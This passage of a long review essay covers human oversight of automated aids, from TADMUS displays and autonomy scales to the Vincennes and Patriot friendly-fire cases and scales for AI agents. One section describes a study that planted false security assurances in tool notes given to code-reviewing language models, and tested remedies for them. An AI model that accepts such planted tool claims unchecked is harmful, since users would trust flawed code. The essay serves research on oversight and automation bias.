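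The reported gains also do not show whether officers would have noticed when the aid's assessment was wrong, or whether seeing the evidence against that assessment would have helped. The laboratory fed data directly from the scenario generator into the display, whereas on a ship the data would come from sensors and operators who make mistakes. Counting responses to right and wrong advice separately, as Christen and Samet did, would have tested the main reason for showing the evidence.

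*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes plans for the program's final experiment. It would compare eight six-person teams using standard simulators with eight that had both the display and about five and a half hours of training in decision making and teamwork. The training included replaying a scenario on the display and discussing where the team had gone wrong. Because the second group received both the display and the training, a better score would not show how much each contributed. Johnston and colleagues had also run five teams with the display alone, mainly to refine the procedure, and reported major difficulty getting raters to agree on scores.

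### Explanations, commitment and evidence in AI experiments

AI researchers often add an explanation to a recommendation, hoping it will help people spot bad advice. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues paired people with AI systems that were about as accurate as the people were. Seeing the AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations supported the AI's answer, while the TADMUS panel also showed evidence against its own assessment.

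In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies with 731 people, using tasks such as finding the exit from a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when they made checking its answer take much less effort than solving the maze alone. This fits the exception to Lehner's model for answers that are easier to check than to find.

Another approach makes people think before they accept advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people, in which they had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's recommendation, or ask to see it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

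The term for these designs, "cognitive forcing", comes from medicine, but the Fort Sill experiments had already compared people who saw a detector's output before answering with people who saw it afterward. Students who answered first mostly rejected even a much better detector, so making people commit first makes the most sense when overreliance is the greater danger. It may worsen results when the aid is very good and people already reject it too often.

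*Human-AI Complementarity*, the 2025 fact-checking study by Google DeepMind researchers, included a test close to Crocoll and Coury's. When an AI assistant gave human raters its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When it gave them only search results and evidence, they relied on it more appropriately. Using the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating otherwise also gave better results than using either alone. Chinnis and colleagues' 1985 screening arrangement divided work similarly.

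*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a study of 32 professional pilots who had to divert to another airport. It compares an AI that recommends an airport with one that helps throughout the decision, for instance by showing the condition of nearby airports. The paper calls the first approach backward, because pilots start from a recommendation and then have to evaluate it. Andre and Wickens made the same argument in the 1990s. The pilots thought further beyond the system's limits when the AI helped throughout the decision, and decided faster with both kinds of help. The paper treats alternatives to recommendations as rare, but the Navy tested one with officers in the 1990s, so this design looks like a rediscovery.

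### The same remedies on a language model

Language models increasingly receive advice from other programs, much as a person using a decision aid does. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had 11 model configurations look for security flaws in computer code. A separate program supplied notes about each piece of code, and the researchers planted false ones. These were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

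False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75 percent of the flawed functions with true notes, but 64 percent with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any model and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the check and found it. The DeepSeek model disputed 80 percent of false alarms in its answers but only 28 percent of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances, so it could usually find the error but often did not look for it without being asked.

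They then tried several ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the share of flawed functions that the DeepSeek model found despite false assurances.

| Remedy | First test | Test on new code |
|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | 18 | 8, possibly chance |
| Print the relevant line of code beside each note | No effect | Not tested |
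| Decide before seeing the notes, then reconsider | 5 | Not tested |
| Check claims separately and hide the refuted ones | 6 | Not tested |
| Check claims separately and list the refuted ones | 13 | 12 |

Showing the model the source line of code did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. But the model still received the tool's conclusion, so this was closer to Crocoll and Coury's combined display than to showing evidence alone. Having the model decide first did little to counter false assurances, though it was the only remedy that helped the model use true notes.

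The remedy that still worked on new code resembles the TADMUS panel in showing the decision maker the evidence against a claim. It also has a separate step to establish whether the claim is false, which the Navy's display left to the officers. For a second model, from Alibaba, the gain was only 6 points and could have been chance. Liu and Gao credit older research on people for the idea of automation bias and recent AI experiments for commit-first designs. They do not mention status displays or TADMUS in their review of that research, so listing the contrary evidence appears to be another rediscovery.

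## Scales and cockpit programs for dividing work between people and machines

The designers of the TADMUS display left the decision to fire with the officers. They could have given the program more to do, for instance by letting it act unless an officer objected. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked such choices on a ten-level scale. The two engineers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was developing a similar arm, named the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor of Sheridan's research.

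### Ten levels and four stages

Suppose an operator on a ship uses such a vehicle to stop a leak in a seabed pipeline, and a person or a machine has to decide which valve to close.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the choice |
| 2 | Lists the valves that might stop the leak |
| 3 | Lists them and suggests one |
| 4 | Picks one valve, which the operator may or may not close |
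| 5 | Picks a valve and closes it if the operator approves |
| 6 | Picks a valve and closes it unless the operator objects in time |
| 7 | Closes a valve and always tells the operator afterward |
| 8 | Closes a valve and tells the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Closes a valve and decides whether to tell the operator |
| 10 | Decides whether to close a valve at all, and whether to tell the operator |

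Inattention has opposite effects at levels 5 and 6, which otherwise look similar. Suppose the computer picks the right valve to close 90 times in 100, and the operator fails to look at 20 typical choices, of which 18 are right and two are wrong. At level 5 none of the 20 goes ahead, which delays 18 correct actions and blocks two mistakes. At level 6 all 20 go ahead, including the two mistakes. Level 5 is safer if closing the wrong valve does much more harm than a delay.

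A single scale did not fit even MIT's own equipment. In one project, the operator moved a mechanical arm to a nut and stored the position. A program then gripped the nut, gave it a half turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. Strong resistance meant the nut was still on the bolt, so the program turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment with the control stick or a stop button. The program did nearly all the physical work but had no part in choosing the task.

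Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by giving separate levels of automation to four stages of work, which are gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The undersea vehicle might search for the leak by itself, leave the choice of valve to the operator, and then close the valve by itself. A status display automates analysis, and a recommendation automates part of the decision. The researchers advised designers to consider first how automation would affect people's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable it was and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

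### Programs that inferred what a pilot was doing

Designers using these scales usually fix the division of work in advance. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected harms to such fixed arrangements. In 1986, DARPA had begun work on a more flexible arrangement, the Pilot's Associate, a group of cooperating programs for the pilot of a single-seat fighter. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas led separate teams under Air Force management. The programs monitored the aircraft's condition, assessed threats, planned routes and tactics, and chose what to show the pilot.

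To help without constant instructions, the software had to infer what the pilot was trying to do. Norman Geddes and his colleagues at Search Technology, part of the Lockheed team, used a plan-goal graph, a diagram that links goals, such as surviving a missile attack, to plans that could achieve them, and each plan to its actions. When a pilot turned sharply, the program searched the graph for a plan that would explain the turn. If evading a missile fit, it could bring up the display for releasing decoys. If no current plan fit, the pilot had either made a mistake or started something new. The method is weakest when one action fits several plans. For example, a pilot may turn away to evade a missile or to save fuel.

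Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, describe two ways the program divided work between the crew and the computer. In one, the crew decided before the mission which tasks the computer would take over in each phase. In the other, the computer estimated the pilot's workload during the flight and proposed taking over tasks, and the pilot could refuse. The program ended in the early 1990s with demonstrations in a simulator.

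The Army took the idea further with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which McDonnell Douglas and then Boeing developed in the 1990s for a two-person attack helicopter. Its software selected display pages, removed clutter, adjusted maps and took on some tasks. In a 1999 paper, Christopher Miller and Matthew Hannen explained how crews could correct it. Four buttons on each display showed the program's current assessment of the mission, each crew member's main task, and the program's own main task. If a label was wrong, a crew member could press the button and choose the right task.

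Miller and Hannen compared this system with an advanced cockpit without the associate, using Army crews in a full-mission simulator. Crews reported a lower workload with the associate and thought it helped their performance. They only occasionally had to correct its identification of their tasks, and they found the buttons useful. The Army also flew the software on a modified Apache, which showed that it could run aboard a working helicopter.

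Much of this evidence comes from the crews' own ratings. A crew can correct a wrong inference only after noticing it, so the ratings do not show how often wrong inferences went unnoticed. Counting those cases would require recording what each crew member was trying to do and comparing it with the program's label.

Raeth and Reising wanted the software to act without asking permission every time. They proposed adapting Lee and Moray's model of trust to predict how much work a pilot would be willing to hand over. In Lee and Moray's data, looking back more than one trial did not improve the predictions. But Raeth and Reising used a weighted average of many past moments, and added the danger of combat, because the literature they had read suggested that both would matter. They tried the model on invented missions and had not yet tested it with pilots. Even an accurate version would predict what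 a pilot would accept, which may differ from what is safe. For example, a pilot who has seen no faults for an hour may hand over more work and check it less.

### Ten minutes of manual work

Adaptive automation, which changes the division of work during a task, can also give work back to people. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 as a remedy for complacency. People did the same three cockpit tasks as in the 1993 experiment, again with a program managing the engine gauges, in three 30-minute sessions.

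In one adaptive group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In the other, only people who had been missing too many of the program's failures did. A control group left the gauges to the program throughout. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes of automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more.

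The experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes afterward, so it does not show how often an organization would have to repeat the exercise. It also does not show whether the manual work refreshed people's knowledge of the gauges or only broke the monotony. Someone who reviews an AI system's answers could do something equivalent by solving some cases without seeing the system's answer. This would also measure the reviewer's unaided accuracy.

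Other researchers looked for a signal the computer could use to time the switch. Alan Pope and Edward Bogart of NASA used brain waves. Such a system could respond before a person missed anything, but only if the signal tracked attention to the right task.

Designers can also leave one part of a job to the person permanently. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets, and in one condition the pilot decided when to release a weapon. Pilots in that condition responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots working with full automation. Based on such results, the paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot. But faster responses on a monitoring task do not show that pilots would refuse to fire at a wrongly identified target.

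### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In 2014, with a NASA grant, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation at some stage or automated a later stage. Many of the older papers did not report effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated a rank correlation for each experiment. A value of 1 means a measure always rises with automation, and −1 means it always falls.

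| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen performance after the automation breaks down. This pattern became known as the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. It looked much stronger in six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in decisions if they may have to take over.

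Only two of those six experiments, both from Manzey's group in Berlin, measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1. The display experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Rovira and her colleagues, and Sarter and Schroeder give better support for the boundary between analysis and decision, because they found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information.

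Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the results are therefore weak evidence about complex workplaces. They found no consistent pattern in the four experiments with other participants. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested recovery from a breakdown, and the degree of automation made no difference. But their table includes Sarter and Schroeder's pilots only for routine performance, so it omits the harm that wrong commands did to those pilots' performance.

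Jamieson and Skraaning then published their own test, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator followed test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer help. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that the overall test of this rise was borderline (p = 0.05), but a test for a steady upward trend gave a large effect. Workload and the handling of failures did not change.

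The same 2018 presentation covers three other simulator studies. In one, automation started up a plant while operators handled its failures, and the researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of events. They marked 17 of 144 observations as probable cases, but after experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. In another, mostly with engineers working alone, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not affect how participants handled failures.

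A study by Jamieson and Skraaning raised doubts about whether anyone can assign a level of automation to real work. Three specialists had sorted six plant scenarios by level, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from records of how often and how long each automatic device had been active. They could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios, depending on the formula they used.

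Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections to the 2019 experiment:

- The failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close. The computer that guided the operators never failed.
- The awareness test asked which readings mattered, and an experienced operator may know that without knowing the current readings.
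- Operators' own ratings showed more difficulty staying involved at higher levels of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in how crews handled failures.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection is the most serious. A crew with good computer help might well handle a stuck valve better, but that doesn't show how it would do when the computer gives the wrong instruction. A person supervising an AI agent mostly has to catch the agent's own mistakes, so the control room result is little reassurance. Still, Wickens and colleagues accepted that few studies had used real operators in realistic settings, and that nobody yet knew how far the effect applied there. The argument has continued,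 and a later article by Skraaning and Jamieson on what counts as an automation failure drew 15 commentaries.

### The Defense Science Board's objections

Levels would be a poor way to design a system even if the trade-off were reliable. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board panel of outside advisers, urged the Pentagon to abandon them. The panel had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and called them "counter-productive" because they focused on the computer rather than on its work with people. Levels also suggested that a vehicle could stay at one setting for an entire mission, although it might steer itself while a person chose its targets. The panel still favored automation and thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven functions such as automatic landing.

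The panel wanted designers to consider who in the chain of command does which mental work, how this changes during a mission, and what trade-offs the system makes. For example, a program that finds the best plan for expected situations may fail badly in unexpected ones. Three years later, Bornstein (2015) was still presenting this framework to defense companies in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*.

These objections apply more to a label for a whole vehicle than to the original scale, which ranked ways of making one decision. The 2000 version also allows a system to have different levels at different stages. A weakness of the board's framework is that it lists what designers should consider but does not predict how well people will perform, so an experiment could hardly prove it wrong.

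Some companies had trouble using levels in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that began with strict levels for cockpit automation. Pilots combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that did not fit a single ranking, and several airlines dropped the levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the scales useful, and nobody said yes. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied to such complaints that simpler or more detailed versions could make the idea more useful to designers.

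### Autonomy scales for AI agents

Researchers returned to levels of autonomy with AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools and take many steps toward a goal. In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels named after the user's role. An operator directs the agent, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work with it. A consultant gives the agent advice when it asks, an approver decides only on risky or specified actions, and an observer can watch the agent and stop it. They treated autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a company could give a very capable agent little freedom.

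Also in 2025, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face ranked agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, calls tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argued that nobody should build agents at that level.

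The two scales measure different things. An agent that writes and runs code is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale even if a person approves every line, while Feng and colleagues would call that person an approver. Sheridan and Verplank would put the approval at level 5. Their levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in whether the machine reports what it has done, which the new scales largely leave out. When an agent takes hundreds of steps, a supervisor who learns about an action only by asking may never find out about an important one. The 1978 scale does not fit Feng and colleagues' collaborator well, because it assumes that one side proposes and the other responds.

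The Defense Science Board's objection also applies to AI agents. The same agent might read files freely, ask before deleting them and have no access to a bank account, so a single number would not show the permissions that matter most. A supervisor could instead assign a level to each kind of action.

People also change the level of automation as they gain experience. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They had moved from approving each action to stepping in when they saw a problem, which is roughly a move from level 5 to level 6 or 7. The extra interruptions suggest that they were still paying attention, but the figures don't measure what share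 of the agent's mistakes they caught. Older research found that people who watch reliable automation miss many of its failures.

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) applies the four stages to generative AI and argues that it automates all of them at once. This is true of an agent that researches a purchase and then makes it, but a person who asks a chatbot for a draft still decides whether to send it. The paper also argues that researchers established the lumberjack effect only with trained operators in narrow fields, so its strength among untrained users is unknown. But most people in the 2014 analysis were students with a little practice, so the gap in training is smaller than the paper suggests. The range of tasks is a bigger difference, because those students knew what the automation was for, while a chatbot's user may ask it about anything.

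### Crew member, teammate or tool

Some researchers preferred to think of the machine as a member of a team instead of assigning it a level of automation. From 1988 to 1997, American, British and German military researchers held a series of workshops on the "human-electronic crew". The first was about whether people and machines could work together, and the 1994 meeting in Cambridge, England, was about whether people could trust the team.

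Reising helped edit the proceedings, and his 1998 report with Raeth shows what he meant by such words. The "electronic crewmember" watched the situation and took on work so that the pilot could manage the mission. Pilots kept final responsibility, and the aircraft remained their tool. Trust mattered because it affected how much work a pilot would hand over. Robert Taylor, a British organizer of the workshops, later helped develop a six-level scale for what the computer could do. Pilots agreed in advance on a level for each task, from doing nothing without an order to acting alone.

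The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed work by teams of people and AI for the Air Force in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The committee, led by Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, supported the idea of such teams but did not treat people and AI as equals. It expected AI to need human supervision for the foreseeable future and listed many research needs, including ways to help people understand what an AI system is doing and when to trust it. Slides for a National Academies event in July 2021 presented earlier research by Onnasch and her colleagues.

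Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the word "teammate" for machines. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that it leads designers to imitate people and makes it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. He prefers to call machines powerful tools that people control. He also disputes the assumption behind a single scale, that more automation must mean less human control. A modern camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer still decides what to shoot and when.

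Supporters of teamwork usually mean specific behavior. In a 2004 paper, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues wrote that a good team member is predictable, accepts direction and shows others what it is doing and intends to do. The buttons in the Army's helicopter did some of this, and Shneiderman could accept them as good controls for a tool. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the word "teamwork" affects designers and users. Jamieson and Skraaning warned that relying on teamwork alone could narrow designers' thinking, as they believed levels of automation had done.

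A 1996 experiment suggests that the word affects users too. Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had students rank items by their value for surviving in a desert, discuss the ranking with a computer, and then revise it. Students who expected to be evaluated jointly with the computer rated its information higher and moved their rankings closer to the computer's than students who expected to be evaluated alone. The experiment did not compare good advice with bad, so it cannot show whether the team did better.

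## What happened with Aegis and Patriot in combat

Two sets of mistakes by crews supervising automated weapons in combat are unusually well documented. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air defense system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing about 290 people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. Patriot is a much better example of people trusting a machine too much than the *Vincennes* is, though writers often cite both.

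### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner stayed inside its airway, climbed steadily and broadcast a civilian identification code. The ship's missiles hit it about seven minutes after takeoff. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (US Department of Defense, 1988) reports his team's findings and compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

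The crew's first mistake was identifying the airliner as a possible F-14 fighter. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radar query with a code, and Mode II codes are military. As the airliner left the airport, the ship's identification supervisor selected it on his screen and queried it with a separate device. He left that device querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds, though the airliner had moved on. It picked up Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced a possible F-14. Fogarty thought the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis's main computer never attached the military code to the airliner and showed only its civilian one.

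The crew also came to believe that the aircraft was descending toward them. The table compares the altitudes on the tapes with what crew members recalled.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis (feet) | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 20 | about 10,000, climbing | Starting to descend |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 (one operator), 7,700 (another) |
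| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 (one operator), 10,000 and descending (another) |

Some of these memories may have formed after the shot. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the falling aircraft 33 seconds after the first missile hit. But the captain, Will Rogers, heard before he fired that the aircraft was losing altitude and gaining speed. Meanwhile, some of the crew were reading the correct, rising altitude aloud in radio warnings to the aircraft, which gave it as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet.

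The false information also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the aircraft had been diving, outside its airway and flying faster than 500 miles per hour. All three statements were wrong. Without the tapes, investigators would have had much less evidence against the crew's account.

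Aegis had the right altitude and code, so this was not simply overreliance on a machine. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the computer's data. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so it was people who identified the plane as an F-14. Rogers relied on his officers, who relied on a few operators.

The equipment made the mistakes easier to make. The identification device gave no obvious sign that it was still querying the airport. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so officers had to read it from a small display at their own consoles and remember earlier figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The later TADMUS display was partly an attempt to fix this.

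### How investigators divided the blame

Navy medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested that a petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting the data to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer was calling out the aircraft's range as it approached and others might have mistaken the ranges for altitudes. "Eleven, ten, nine" would sound like a dive to someone expecting altitudes in thousands of feet.

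Gary Klein later discussed a third possibility, a mix-up over track numbers, the labels that identify each contact. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 went to a distant aircraft. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but his timeline shows that an operator looked up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the missiles hit, and called up an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 360 knots at the time, but the ship later reported its speed as 445. This fits a mix-up, although a mix-up does not explain the reported altitude of 7,800 feet.

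The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He gave a letter of censure to the air warfare officer, who had passed the report to Rogers without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the crew would have treated any unidentified aircraft as hostile. He advised withdrawing the censure, and the secretary of defense agreed. Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. He held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly so near a battle, while Crowe held Iran mainly responsible.

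Crist and Fogarty also saw problems in how Rogers had organized his crew. He had moved his best air warfare officer to a seat beside him, leaving an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. The officer beside Rogers also had to report to headquarters by radio, which Fogarty concluded made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a 1992 thesis hosted on the declassified-documents website The Black Vault, also looks for causes in organization and context, whereas other studies had focused on stress.

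Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. The laboratory finding that people monitor automation worst when they have other tasks is relevant, but in this case the automation was correct, and the *Vincennes* crew failed to check one another's reports against it.

### How Patriot shot down two friendly jets

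Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. These are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The Army used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and again in 2003.

In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. John Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

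The crew queried the jet's transponder to check the classification and got no answer. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the battery lacked the codes for one kind of query and that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed to answer another. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew also had incomplete information about nearby air traffic. The ministry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had held fire.

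Accounts differ on how long the crew had. Hawley gives less than ten seconds and the British ministry about a minute, perhaps because the two accounts count from different moments. The difference matters for assigning blame, because a well-trained crew might use a minute to question a classification, but in ten seconds it could do little except follow a rule it had already learned.

The Army then had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system could fire. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this safeguard failed in April, when a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18:

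- Radar interference produced a false track, which the system took for a ballistic missile.
- The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
- The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
- The missile's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and found the F/A-18.

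Standby had turned level 6 into something like level 5, because nothing could fire until a person acted. But the director thought of that action as preparation, not as approval to fire. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A designer could have prevented this by requiring a separate command to fire. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because the director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, and doubted that the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

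The Tornado is the clearer case of overreliance, because the crew accepted a wrong classification. In the F/A-18 case, the director also believed there was a missile when there was none, but he had not yet decided to shoot at it.

### What Hawley found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defense, asked the laboratory to explain how Patriot had got into this position. He wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

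They traced the losses to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what those jobs were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures never included this information. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors and never tested whether they could. After the 1991 war, the Patriot community's motto was in effect "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Hawley called this a norm of "unwarranted trust in automation".

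The crews' training made the problem worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticized "rote drills" that taught crews to carry out a sequence correctly but gave them no practice judging doubtful tracks. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley was careful not to blame the operators too much, who had done what the Army taught them.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control as making firing decisions through conscious problem solving rather than uncritically accepting the system's recommendations. By that definition, a person who can veto the system may still not have positive control. Hawley concluded in 2017 that Patriot with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". Similarly, in Lehner's model, a crew that accepts nearly all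 advice, right or wrong, scores about the same as the aid alone.

The combat figures are too small to prove Hawley's conclusion. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements in 2003. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles, and two hit friendly jets. That is a friendly-fire rate of 18 percent, but with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The crews who trusted the system were also right nine times, and more skeptical crews might have let a missile through. The better evidence for Hawley's conclusion is the agreement among the inquiries, the training records and later tests.

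He also became more pessimistic about training as a remedy. In 2006 he and his colleagues set out a program for training crews to handle unreliable automation. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, and said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, better training would reduce such accidents but not eliminate them.

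### What the Army changed

After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask. Patriot crews fired no more shots in that campaign, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

In the longer term, the Army introduced new software and more oversight of firing decisions. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to question the system's classifications. A 2004 Defense Science Board review had recommended more human control, and training that included confusing scenarios and surprises. The Army also tested having a larger command post make the firing decision, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough.

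The new software underwent an operational test in 2006. The test unit completed its training events but did not reach the required level of skill. During the test, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", so the new software had not solved the problem by itself. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test could not show how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from the training. In 2017 Hawley reported that training was still not much longer than before, that people still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred when a test departed from its script.

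### The warning of 1994

Hawley recalls writing a paper in 1992 about his worries over Patriot's automatic mode, but he did not publish it then. After the 2003 losses, a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The published version, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), cites later research and discusses the losses, so it does not show what he had predicted in 1992.

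Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (1994), which he wrote as a contractor for the Army Research Institute, is safer to rely on. The table compares it with what he and the inquiries found after the losses.

| Problem found after 2003 | In the 1994 report? |
|---|---|
| Operators lose track of the situation and are slow to step in | Yes |
| Operators lose skills that they seldom use | Yes |
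| A person takes part without having real control | Yes |
| The Army trains crews as if the system were manual | Yes |
| Crews trust the system too much | No |
| The system misclassifies aircraft | No |

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, operators had to press keys and switches in response to the machine's decisions. Hawley compared this to making routine log entries, which a person can do without paying attention to what they mean. He wrote that these actions gave decision makers the impression that people had a meaningful role, but that positive control required more than "perfunctory participation". Organizations make the same mistake when they count approvals as proof of human oversight.

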